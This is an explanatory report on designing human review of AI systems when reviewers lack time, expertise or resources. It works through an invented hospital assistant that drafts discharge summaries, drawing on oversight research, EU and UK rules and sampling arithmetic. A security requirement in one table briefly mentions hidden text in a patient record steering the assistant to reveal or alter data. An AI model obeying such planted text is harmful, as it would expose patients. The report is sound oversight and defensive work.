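# Human review of AI systems when reviewers lack time, resources or expertise

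## What human review of AI is meant to assure

In human review of AI, a person checks an AI system, or the work it produces, before others rely on it. Hospitals, banks and public agencies use human review, and regulators in several countries expect it where a mistake could do serious harm. AI systems fail in ways that their developers cannot fully predict or test for. A model can become less accurate as the cases it receives change, an attacker can manipulate it, and it can treat one group worse than another while its average score stays high.

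Human review is meant to provide assurance, which is justified, evidence-based confidence that a system meets stated requirements such as clinical accuracy, privacy or security. A reviewer's signature provides assurance only if the reviewer was able to find a fault and free to act on it. Confidence about one requirement does not carry over to another. For example, a physician's approval of a medical text is evidence that its medical content is correct, but hardly any evidence that the software keeps patient data private.

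In a system review, somebody checks the model as a whole (its data, tests, behaviour and documents) before release or after a change. In an output review, somebody checks a single answer, decision or piece of work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use the example of a tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. A radiologist who corrects the AI-generated report for one patient is doing an output review. If the tool's designer notices accuracy slipping over many scans and retrains the model, someone should do a system review of the new version before radiologists use it again.

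A system review supports a claim about how an AI tool behaves in general, but it doesn't show whether the tool read a particular scan correctly. An output review can protect the patient whose scan is being checked, but a radiologist who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice that the tool misses more bleeds in women than in men. Output review is often human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person must check or approve the work before it takes effect, though a hospital may also check a sample of reports afterward.

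In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft discharge summaries, which family doctors use to learn what happened to a patient in hospital and what treatment should follow. The assistant drafts 400 summaries a day, and 2% contain a serious error, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. The hospital has two reviewers, each with six usable hours a day, and properly checking one summary against the patient's record takes six minutes.

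### Oversight and its layers

Lawmakers and researchers usually speak of human oversight, a broader term than review. Gaube and colleagues propose a working definition of oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

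Because oversight must be "deliberate", the invented hospital cannot count it as oversight when a ward nurse happens to spot a wrong dose in a summary. She has prevented harm, but nobody gave her the task or trained her for it. Gaube and colleagues also separate three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The next level is error detection, where the person has to recognise bad output that the system presents as good. The highest is synergy, where the person overrides the bad output and leaves the good output alone, and the pair does better than either would without the other. The invented hospital needs at least error detection. To claim synergy, it would also have to show that its reviewers do not spoil sound summaries.

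Oversight usually takes place in several layers, and Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three. In real-time oversight, people watch the work as it happens and can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm. The two reviewers in the invented hospital do this kind of oversight. In systemic oversight, people examine the system's behaviour across many cases, often over days or weeks, and may retrain or redesign the system, or change the task and staffing around it. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who orders that a model be retrained, based on patient reports.

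Much depends on whether the layers pass information to one another. A reviewer who corrects the same kind of dosing error every morning protects those patients, but the cause remains unless she can report the pattern to someone with the power to change the system. Gaube and colleagues note that the layers describe roles and that one person may fill several, as when a radiologist uses a tool, overrides it and reports its faults upward. This is convenient for a hospital short of staff, but it also means that one overworked person may be responsible for all three layers.

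Gaube and colleagues define oversight around a system in use, so a check before first release fits this scheme poorly. The systemic layer is best thought of as system review continued after release, when real cases begin to provide evidence that no test set contained.

### What an effective reviewer needs

Assigning people to these layers does not make them effective. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk. They argue that overseers are effective, meaning that they can reliably mitigate risk, if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

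Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. What this requires depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem to the supplier. An overseer has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option" if the stop button does not work or if everybody in the office ignores the overseer's objections.

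Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the decision at hand: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would lead to. The overseer can still be unsure about a good deal.

Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can take it away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Self-control therefore depends partly on how managers design the work.

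To have fitting intentions, an overseer must want to reduce the risks, with due regard to the interests of users and others. Someone who has ill intent or has stopped caring does not meet this requirement. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on the psychology of work, adds that designers cannot keep out people with bad motives, but that a motivating and satisfying job may make good motives more likely.

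Sterz and colleagues connect the conditions to moral responsibility. On the account they adopt, a person is responsible for an outcome if he or she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. An effective overseer is then a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If a hospital denies a reviewer the time to read the record, she is not responsible, on this account, for an error that only the record could have revealed, even if her job description assigns her that responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support. In its study, which involved a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. Because participants reported how they felt, these results bear more on the sense of responsibility than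 on how well anyone performed.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the harm it prevents, while Sterz and colleagues judge it by the overseer's position. The difference matters to anyone setting up a review, because a manager can inspect the overseer's position before the first summary goes out, while measuring results takes time. But the inspection shows only that a reviewer could catch errors, so testing is needed to find out whether she does.

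Sterz and colleagues also list factors that help or hinder each condition. The table below shows how the factors closest to a shortage of time, resources or expertise would apply in the invented hospital. Sterz and colleagues list expertise and training as factors that help, so the table shows what happens without them.

| What is lacking | Conditions at risk | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
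| Time for each check | Epistemic access; in extreme cases causal power | The reviewer approves a summary before she has opened the patient's record |
| Rest | Epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions | Late in the shift she reads every line and takes in little |
| Expertise in the subject | Epistemic access; sometimes causal power | She cannot tell that a dose is wrong for a patient with kidney failure |
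| Training for the role | All four | She does not know which errors the assistant tends to make, or how to send a draft back |
| Freedom from conflicting duties | Fitting intentions | She also has to free beds by noon, and each rejected draft delays a discharge |

Epistemic access is the condition most exposed to these shortages, since time, rest, expertise and training all affect it, but fixing one shortage does not make up for another. An expert who has no time to look at the chart will not be helped by another pharmacology course, nor will an extra hour help someone who would not recognise the mistake.

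Reviewers may well run short of time before they run short of expertise. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect this in AI laboratories, where models now write most of the new code. They argue that the volume of output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer review comments per line, a rough proxy for attention. Hospitals differ from software projects, but the reasoning still applies because a clinician may find each summary easy to judge and still not have time to judge them all.

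A shortage of resources is harder to classify because Sterz and colleagues do not treat it as one factor. Gaube and colleagues come closer with their preconditions for monitoring, which require the overseer to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Monitoring suffers when information is hidden, late or scattered across several computer systems. A reviewer who can see the draft but has no login for the laboratory results lacks a resource, and so again loses epistemic access. Money and targets can also damage a reviewer's intentions, and Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward accepting AI output quickly.

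The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and the table does not show measured effects. Sterz and colleagues say that some of the links depend on context and need considerable empirical research. They also leave open how much of each condition is enough. They defend the vagueness of "sufficient" and "fitting" by arguing that different settings call for different levels, which is fair, but the organisation then has to set and justify the level.

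### What the rules require of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of the rules considered here. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal class that covers AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) and a list of sensitive uses (Annex III). Providers, the organisations that supply these systems, have a basic duty to design them to allow human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under Article 14(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build these measures into the product, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

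Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be in a position to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
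- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14(5) of the Act, in the copy published by the data-protection firm DATUREX, bars a deployer from acting on certain biometric identifications until at least two competent people have separately confirmed them, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

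Sterz and colleagues match these provisions to their own conditions. The powers to override and to stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and the duties about understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, since the law deals with conduct. They also note that Article 14(4) covers the system's output but does not mention its input. This is a serious gap for a discharge summary, because a reviewer who has not seen the patient's record cannot know what the assistant left out. Bodkin and colleagues read Article 14 as poorly specifying how much a reviewer must understand. Neither Article 14(4) nor Article 26(2) mentions time or workload, unless "support" is read to include them.

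None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. One reason lawmakers gave was that the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus also requires providers and deployers only to take measures that support AI literacy among their staff, whereas the Act previously required them to ensure it.

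The invented discharge assistant might fall outside the high-risk class. According to a recital in the Omnibus, a system intended solely for user assistance or service efficiency does not perform a safety function, and a supplier could argue that a tool that drafts text for clinicians fits that description. A hospital would have grounds to disagree if its doctors rely on the drafts for doses. Software that is itself a medical device may also count as high-risk on other grounds.

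Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more direct about working conditions. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects reviewers to have appropriate qualifications, adequate training, a manageable caseload and enough time for each task. It also expects them to be independent and able to influence senior decisions. These expectations are not the wording of a statute, but an organisation that ignores them may find it hard to show that a person had any meaningful part in a decision.

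The ICO expects a log of every case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, with reasons. But Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output pass, because agreeing takes no extra work. The ICO elsewhere recommends logging review decisions more generally, which suggests that organisations could reduce this problem by requiring reviewers to explain a share of their approvals too, so that agreeing is no longer a sure way to avoid the extra work.

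The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes "effective challenge" as part of good practice for banks. This means that objective experts critically analyse a model's risks and bring about changes to it, from development through to monitoring in use. Reviewers need the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence within the organisation to get changes made. A junior analyst, for example, may find a genuine flaw in a model but lack the rank to delay its launch.

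Supervisors revised this guidance in April 2026 and left out the kinds of AI that now attract most attention. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the revision on 17 April, excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve issued the revision as letter SR 26-2 and withdrew its 2011 predecessor, SR 11-7. The definition of a model also suggests that generative AI is outside the guidance, since it covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, and a drafted paragraph is not obviously a quantitative estimate.

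The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, even for the models it covers. Banks are still expected to control the chatbots and agents it excludes. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's commentary, quotes the guidance as saying that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside its scope. The agencies also announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In the meantime, a bank that wants effective challenge for a language model must decide for itself who is qualified to provide it.

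## Matching the reviewers' expertise to the requirements

An organisation has to decide what reviewers will judge before it can decide who is qualified to review a model. Few people can judge medical content, privacy and security equally well, so the organisation has to break "fit for use" into separate requirements and find somebody competent to judge each one.

### From one question to eight requirements

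Engineers in aviation, railways and other safety-critical industries write assurance cases. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The engineers start with one claim about the whole system and keep splitting it into narrower claims until a test result, an inspection or some other concrete fact can directly support each of the narrowest claims. A reviewer can then work back up, asking at each level whether the lower claims, if true, are enough to establish the one above.

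Splitting the claim matters because, as Hawkins and Kelly argue in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, reviewers can tell whether evidence is sufficient only by considering how well it addresses specific, explicit claims. A large batch of correct discharge summaries is good evidence about ordinary patients, but poor evidence about patients with kidney failure if the batch included hardly any of them. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues point out in *Combining Software Evidence* that a structured argument helps developers see which pieces of evidence they need and helps reviewers see whether the set is complete.

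In the invented hospital, the top claim might be that the assistant is fit to draft discharge summaries for the hospital's patients. "The summaries are accurate" would be a poor requirement under it, because nobody could say what would prove it false. "Every dose in the draft matches the patient's record" is better, because a pharmacist can find a counterexample by comparing the draft with the record. The table sets out one requirement for each of eight competences, though a real hospital would have several for most of them.

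| Competence | Requirement | Evidence the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical content | Doses, allergies and diagnoses match the record, and the draft omits nothing the family doctor needs | A sample of drafts, each compared with the full record |
| Statistics | The measured rate of serious errors is precise enough to compare with the hospital's limit | The sampling plan, the sample size and the margin of error |
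| Machine learning | Test results predict how the assistant will perform on this hospital's patients, including after an update | A comparison of test cases with training data, and results before and after each update |
| Security | Text hidden in a record or a referral letter cannot make the assistant reveal or change other patients' data | Attempted attacks and their results, and a list of what the assistant can access |
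| Privacy law | The hospital has a lawful basis for each use of patient data, and the supplier receives no more than it needs | A map of where the data go, and the supplier's contract |
| Fairness | Serious errors are no more common for some groups of patients than for others | Error rates by group, with enough patients in each group |
| Interface design | A doctor can see which entry in the record supports each statement, and can easily correct the draft | Trials in which doctors use the screen while somebody observes them |
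| Ward practice | The summary reaches the family doctor in time, on nights and weekends too | Observation of several shifts, and a trial on one ward |

Some of this evidence needs two specialists. A clinician is needed to recognise serious errors in the assistant's drafts, but if she finds them in two drafts out of 100, she could easily take the 2% rate at face value. A statistician would add that the usual 95% interval around that estimate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the assistant might be very good or quite dangerous.

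Nearly all of the table concerns system review. The hospital's two daily reviewers mainly need the first competence, some of the last, and access to the records. They can notice a missing allergy, for example, without knowing privacy law.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the hospital is choosing a panel for the system review, and each candidate has a 70% chance of having each of the eight competences, independently of the others. The chance that a given candidate has all eight is 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

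For each competence, a panel needs only one member who has it. The probability that all three members of a panel lack a given competence is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so the probability that at least one has it is 97.3%. The probability that the panel covers all eight competences is 0.973⁸, or about 80%. A panel of *n* reviewers covers all eight with probability (1 − 0.3ⁿ)⁸, which is about 94% for four reviewers.

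These figures differ from coverage, which is the share of requirements that at least one reviewer is competent to judge. Three-person panels cover 97% of requirements on average, but one panel in five has at least one requirement that nobody on it can judge, and the system may fail that requirement.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers' gaps are unrelated. But people tend to recruit colleagues, who have often had the same training. If three reviewers had exactly the same competences, the panel's chance of full coverage would fall from 80% to 6%, the same as for a single reviewer.

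In a milder and more realistic case, each candidate has a 90% chance of having each of six competences but only a 10% chance of having each of the other two, say security and machine learning. The average probability is still 0.7, and the candidates are still independent of one another in every other way.

| Reviewers on the panel | Full coverage if every competence is equally common | Full coverage if two competences are rare |
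|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 47% | 3% |
| 3 | 80% | 7% |
| 4 | 94% | 12% |

Adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps, because each one probably lacks the same two competences. Replacing one of the three reviewers with a specialist who has both rare competences works far better, even if she has none of the other six. The two remaining reviewers then have a 94% chance of covering those six, which is as good as the four-person panel in the first column. A hospital with a small budget should therefore fill in the requirements table first and then recruit for the empty rows.

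The 0.7 figure is an assumption, and real competence comes in degrees. Having one competence can also make a person more likely to have another, as when a statistician has learned some machine learning, so the chance of finding a good all-rounder is somewhat higher than 6%. The calculation is mainly useful for comparing recruitment methods. It does not predict how many faults a panel will find, because a competent reviewer can still miss one.

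### How much difference expertise makes

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, offers some evidence on whether a hospital without a specialist could rely on an intelligent generalist to look up what she does not know. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions and tried to make them hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled non-experts got 34% right with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes. Guessing among the four options would have earned 25%. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for mistakes identified in retrospect.

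The gap in knowledge is wider than the gap in scores. If people either know an answer or guess at random, those who score 34% know about 12% of the answers, while those who score 65% know about 53%. This model is crude because people can also rule out some of the options, but it suggests that half an hour of searching is a weak substitute for training. The result probably exaggerates the gap for everyday work, because the questions were meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. Checking a draft against a patient's record is also a different task from answering a hard question from scratch.

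Even the experts got about a third of the questions wrong before the adjustment. Expert vetting can also miss a surprising number of faults. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these errors were real and said a thorough human review would follow.

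The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. The errors affected both the base set, where Epoch changed or removed 43% of the problems, and the set of exceptionally difficult problems, where it changed or removed 38%. The notice in May described fatal errors, and the 42% should not be read as a count of those.

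Lack of time may be part of the explanation. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a vetter who does not solve the problem independently has to trust some of the author's reasoning. Discharge summaries are much easier to check, so the share of approved summaries that are wrong is likely to be well below 42%. The episode is still a good reason to have a second specialist re-examine a sample of approved work, even when the first was well qualified.

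### Knowing the subject and knowing the system

A reviewer may know the subject thoroughly but know little about the system she is reviewing. Tim Kelly, an authority on safety arguments, described this problem in a 2007 paper on reviewing assurance cases. According to Yu and colleagues' account of the paper, people who write a case may assume that reviewers know as much about the system and its context as the developers do. Most reviewers know much less, so the case may confuse them.

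Long safety cases make this worse. Yu and colleagues mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers then have to dig the argument out of the paperwork, which Kelly called "industrial archaeology", and some give up and comment on the presentation instead. A hospital could easily get a review like that from an outside machine-learning expert who has two days and a folder of the supplier's documents.

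Kelly's remedy was to review in four steps, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) took up. The reviewer first makes sure that she understands the argument. She then checks that it is properly constructed, and after that whether it states enough for anyone to judge it. Only in the fourth step does she criticise it and try to defeat it. The order protects her from attacking, or approving, an argument that she has misread. (Yu and colleagues tried language models as reviewers of such cases and concluded that they still need people to refine the results.)

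Developers can help narrow the gap by writing down what they take for granted. For example, the supplier of the hospital's assistant may know that the assistant reads only notes from the current admission. A clinician who does not know this could check a draft against those same notes and approve it, missing a penicillin allergy recorded only in a note from four years ago. She has the expertise to recognise the danger, but does not know that she needs to check the older notes.

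### When competent reviewers disagree

Two well-qualified people can look at the same work and reach different verdicts. Researchers often measure how closely they agree with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

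Suppose the invented hospital's two reviewers read the same 100 drafts, and each sends back ten for serious or minor faults. Five of the ten are the same for both reviewers, so each rejects another five alone and both pass the remaining 85. They agree on 90 of the 100 drafts, but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them rejected. If each had picked ten drafts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, mostly because both pass most drafts. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

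In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed research on how organisations put principles of responsible AI into practice. Two of them decided which papers to include. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.43 when they screened 2,131 titles and abstracts, and 0.28 when they read 455 papers in full. They attributed the lower figure to ambiguity in applying their criteria to borderline papers, and settled the conflicts by discussion.

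Kappa tends to be low when one verdict is rare, which may partly explain the score of 0.28. Only 29 of the 455 papers got through. If both screeners had accepted papers at that rate, a kappa of 0.28 would mean they agreed on about 91% of them. Still, the two screeners worked in the same university department and had written criteria, so even people in the same profession can read a requirement differently. The easiest precaution is to have reviewers judge the same small batch before the review begins, and to rewrite any requirement they disagree on.

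Reviewers from different professions may also judge correctness differently. Nirujan and colleagues observe that technical teams may judge it by statistical performance over a whole population, whereas business staff and subject specialists may care whether an individual result crosses a threshold that matters in practice. They did not measure how common this difference is. In the invented hospital, an engineer might see that 98% of the assistant's drafts are free of serious errors, while a ward pharmacist sees eight patients a day with a serious error in their summaries. Both have the figures right, and they will keep disagreeing until the hospital states how many serious errors it will accept and of what kind.

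A high kappa can mislead, because kappa measures agreement rather than correctness. Two pharmacists from the same training programme may agree perfectly and still miss the same drug interaction.

### Deciding who answers for what

The requirements table identifies the competence a reviewer needs, but the reviewer also has to know whom to question and who was supposed to do the work. Human oversight received relatively little attention in the 44 studies that Nirujan and colleagues analysed, and few of the studies offered concrete ways to assign responsibility.

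*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that tries to match reviewers' expertise to the requirements. It is intended for assurance professionals from outside the organisation that builds or uses the system, because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. Its central component is a responsibility matrix. The rows are six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities that the system affects. The columns are the stages in a system's life, from deciding whether AI is worth using, through data, modelling and testing, to deployment and monitoring. Each cell shows how much responsibility one group has at one stage.

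Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because the right entries differ between systems, although they expect some responsibilities, such as the developers' responsibility for modelling, to be heavy in almost every system. For the fairness requirement in the invented hospital, the developers might have to supply error rates by group, the hospital's deployment team might repeat the measurement on local patients, and patients' representatives might advise on which groups to compare. A reviewer who finds no figures for patients who speak through an interpreter would then know whether to ask the developers or the hospital.

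The rest of the prototype sets out how to review a system using the matrix. An assurance professional interviews people from each group and collects documents, data and code. She then grades each aspect of the system on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process that people followed and once for the outcome. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest of which means that the reviewer did not have enough access to judge. This is sensible, because a reviewer who can only choose between pass and fail may pass a system to hide that she couldn't judge it.

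Kim and colleagues piloted the prototype on a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees, and on a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. They also gave six experts in assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views. The pilots revealed real problems. For example, the developers of the tagging tool had not properly consulted its intended users, and one designer described the result as something "no one was asking for".

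Kim and colleagues admit that their evidence is thin. They collected no data on how either system performed, so they tested the questions about process much more than the grading of outcomes. They had also used interviews about the tagging tool to help develop the grading scale that they then applied to it, and the tool was already out of use. Nobody from an affected community took part. Some of the non-technical participants struggled with the questions, and one end-user of the housing tool doubted whether her answers had helped, since the subject was so far from her usual way of thinking. This matters for a method meant to draw on everyone's knowledge, because ward nurses can be included in a matrix and still be given questions they can't answer.

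The experts also disagreed about who should do the reviewing. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside review, because internal teams often know the system and the business better. This objection rests on the knowledge gap that Kelly describes. It has force, but an internal team that knows the system well may also have helped to build it, and so may be less independent. An outside reviewer working with a well-briefed internal partner is probably the best compromise where the stakes justify the cost.

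*The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (Gren and Dobslaw, 2026) gives subject specialists the final say on whether the system's output is correct, and technical teams cannot overrule them. The specialists work in four stages. They first specify what the system should do and where its limits lie, and then organise the documents it will rely on. Next, they test the system in a dialogue in which the AI proposes test cases and the specialists refine them, typically over three to five rounds. Once the system is in use, they keep checking it and turn each fault they find into a new test.

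Named specialists are responsible for each area of knowledge throughout, so no expert first sees the system the week before launch, as commonly happens. This takes a large amount of expert time. Gren and Dobslaw concede that putting the documents in order adds to the specialists' work before it reduces it. The specialists also have to stay in practice, because someone who no longer writes summaries may lose the skill of judging them.

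Their account of testing relies on "early tests" and impressions from workplaces, and gives no figures. They report, for instance, that converting badly formatted Word files into clean text "substantially" improved the answers of a human-resources system. Their most useful observation is that subject specialists often do not know how to manage a set of tests, while technically skilled staff often cannot judge the content. They suggest hiring specialists with technical skills and building tools that need no programming. Until a hospital can do that, it will need to pair subject specialists with technical staff.

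Gren and Dobslaw also found that senior experts often disagreed about what their organisation's policy was. If one person clearly owns the documents, that person can decide. Otherwise, the experts have to agree before the system can rely on the documents, which may itself be useful. For example, if a hospital's consultants disagree about when to restart a blood thinner after surgery, the hospital should find that out before an AI system starts drafting the instructions.

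### Combining the verdicts

After the reviewers report, someone has to combine their verdicts into one decision. The simplest rule is a majority vote, which works well when all the voters are competent on the same question but badly when only one of them is.

Suppose a security specialist and two clinicians review the assistant's defences. If there is a serious flaw, the specialist has an 80% chance of noticing it and each clinician a 20% chance. If there is none, each of the three has a 5% chance of raising a false objection. The table shows the results of three rules, assuming the reviewers judge independently.

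| Rule | Chance of catching a real flaw | Chance of rejecting a sound system |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must object | 30% | 0.7% |
| The specialist decides | 80% | 5% |
| Any one of the three can block | 87% | 14% |

The majority rule wastes most of the specialist's knowledge, because her objection succeeds only if at least one of the clinicians also sees the flaw. Three security specialists of the same ability would catch it 90% of the time by majority, with false objections still at 0.7%. But this takes three times as many specialists, and the result depends on their not sharing blind spots.

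For most requirements, the competent specialist should be able to block release on her own. Gren and Dobslaw's rule gives that power to the subject specialists on questions of content. The invented hospital would have to give it to the security engineer, the privacy lawyer and the others as well, each within their own row of the table. This also has drawbacks. If eight specialists each independently have a 5% chance of objecting wrongly, they will block a sound system about 34% of the time on the first attempt. A specialist may also become too cautious, since colleagues are more likely to blame her for a flaw she missed than for a delay she caused.

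The hospital can limit these drawbacks by asking the specialist to put every veto in writing, stating which requirement the system fails and what evidence would change her mind. The notation that Yu and colleagues use for assurance cases distinguishes two kinds of objection. A rebuttal is a supported counter-argument, such as a successful attack on the assistant. An undercutting objection adds facts that weaken the existing argument, such as that the supplier tested the defences on an older version. The distinction matters because a successful attack calls for a repair, whereas a test on the wrong version may only need repeating.

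Adjudication, in which another person hears both sides and decides, is best kept for disputes that the specialists cannot settle themselves. Some of these disputes are conflicts between requirements. For example, the security engineer may want doctors to log in again after two idle minutes, while the ward sister says they will then leave the summaries until the end of the shift. Both concerns are valid, so someone responsible for the whole service has to choose.

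Adjudication takes up a senior person's time and delays the decision. The adjudicator may also know less about the disputed point than either reviewer, and could then side with whoever sounds more confident. Ordering another test is often better than choosing between them. Adjudication also doesn't catch errors on which the reviewers agree. When the two reviewers read the same 100 drafts, the ten on which they differed would go to an adjudicator, but nobody would recheck the 85 that both had passed.

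No voting rule will catch a fault that falls between two reviewers' specialisms. techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, which sets out the view of the company Synoptix, warns that assessments tend to follow the structure of existing teams. This leaves "risk silos", with some risks well explored and others overlooked. It gives the example of a security breach that introduces bias, turning a technical failure into a fairness problem.

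Something similar could happen in the invented hospital without any attacker. The clinician approves a sample of drafts from a version of the assistant that can read older notes. The privacy lawyer then asks the supplier to restrict the assistant to the current admission, to reduce the data it handles. Both have done their jobs properly, but the assistant now leaves out allergies that appear only in the older notes. To prevent this, the hospital needs a rule that any change made for one requirement triggers a new review of every other requirement whose evidence it affects, and one named person who must identify those requirements. It would also help if the whole panel followed a single patient's case from admission to the family doctor, because the clinician might then notice that the assistant no longer uses the older notes.

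## Deciding how much reviewers can check in the time they have

Reviewers with the right expertise still need enough time to use it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a proposal for limiting how much work enters review, states the condition as a simple inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time a reviewer needs to check one properly, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. The invented hospital produces 400 summaries a day, and each takes six minutes to check, so checking them all would take 40 hours. The two reviewers have 12 hours a day in total, enough to check 120 summaries. Their coverage, the share of outputs reviewed, is therefore 30%, and the other 280 summaries go out unreviewed.

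L is easy to underestimate. Naito counts the time a reviewer needs to work out what kind of statement she is reading, to judge it, and to respond to what she finds. The hospital's six minutes cover only the check. If the reviewers send back one draft in ten and spend another ten minutes resolving each of those, the average rises to seven minutes and they can handle about 103 summaries a day. The calculations below leave out this extra time, so they slightly overstate how much the reviewers can check.

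The number of errors the reviewers catch also depends on their detection rate, the share of real errors in reviewed work that they notice:

errors caught = total errors × share of errors in the reviewed part × detection rate

This example assumes that reviewers detect 70% of the serious errors in the summaries they check, a rate that a real hospital would have to measure. If they choose 120 summaries at random, they catch about 1.7 of the eight serious errors a day (8 × 0.3 × 0.7). If they instead check the 120 summaries that software scores as riskiest, and those contain 80% of the errors, they catch about 4.5 (8 × 0.8 × 0.7) in the same 12 hours.

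The reviewers could also try to read all 400 summaries in 1.8 minutes each. This would catch more errors than random selection if their detection rate stayed above 21%, and more than the risk score if it stayed above 56%. But rushed reviewers tend to become lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Skimming would also leave the hospital with 400 signed summaries a day that appeared to have been properly checked, though nobody had time to do so.

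### What a sample can establish

Random selection catches few errors, but it lets the hospital estimate how often the assistant makes them. On average, the reviewers find 1.7 errors in 120 summaries, or 1.4%. Dividing this by the detection rate of 70% gives the true rate of 2%. A single day's count is a poor estimate, because the reviewers have about a 15% chance of finding no serious errors even on a day with the usual eight.

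A longer run without errors is more informative. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the "rule of three" for trials in which nobody suffers a particular side effect. If researchers see no cases among *n* people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from asking what true rate, *p*, would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

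(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 summaries, *p* is about 1%, so the hospital could say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%, provided its reviewers never miss an error.

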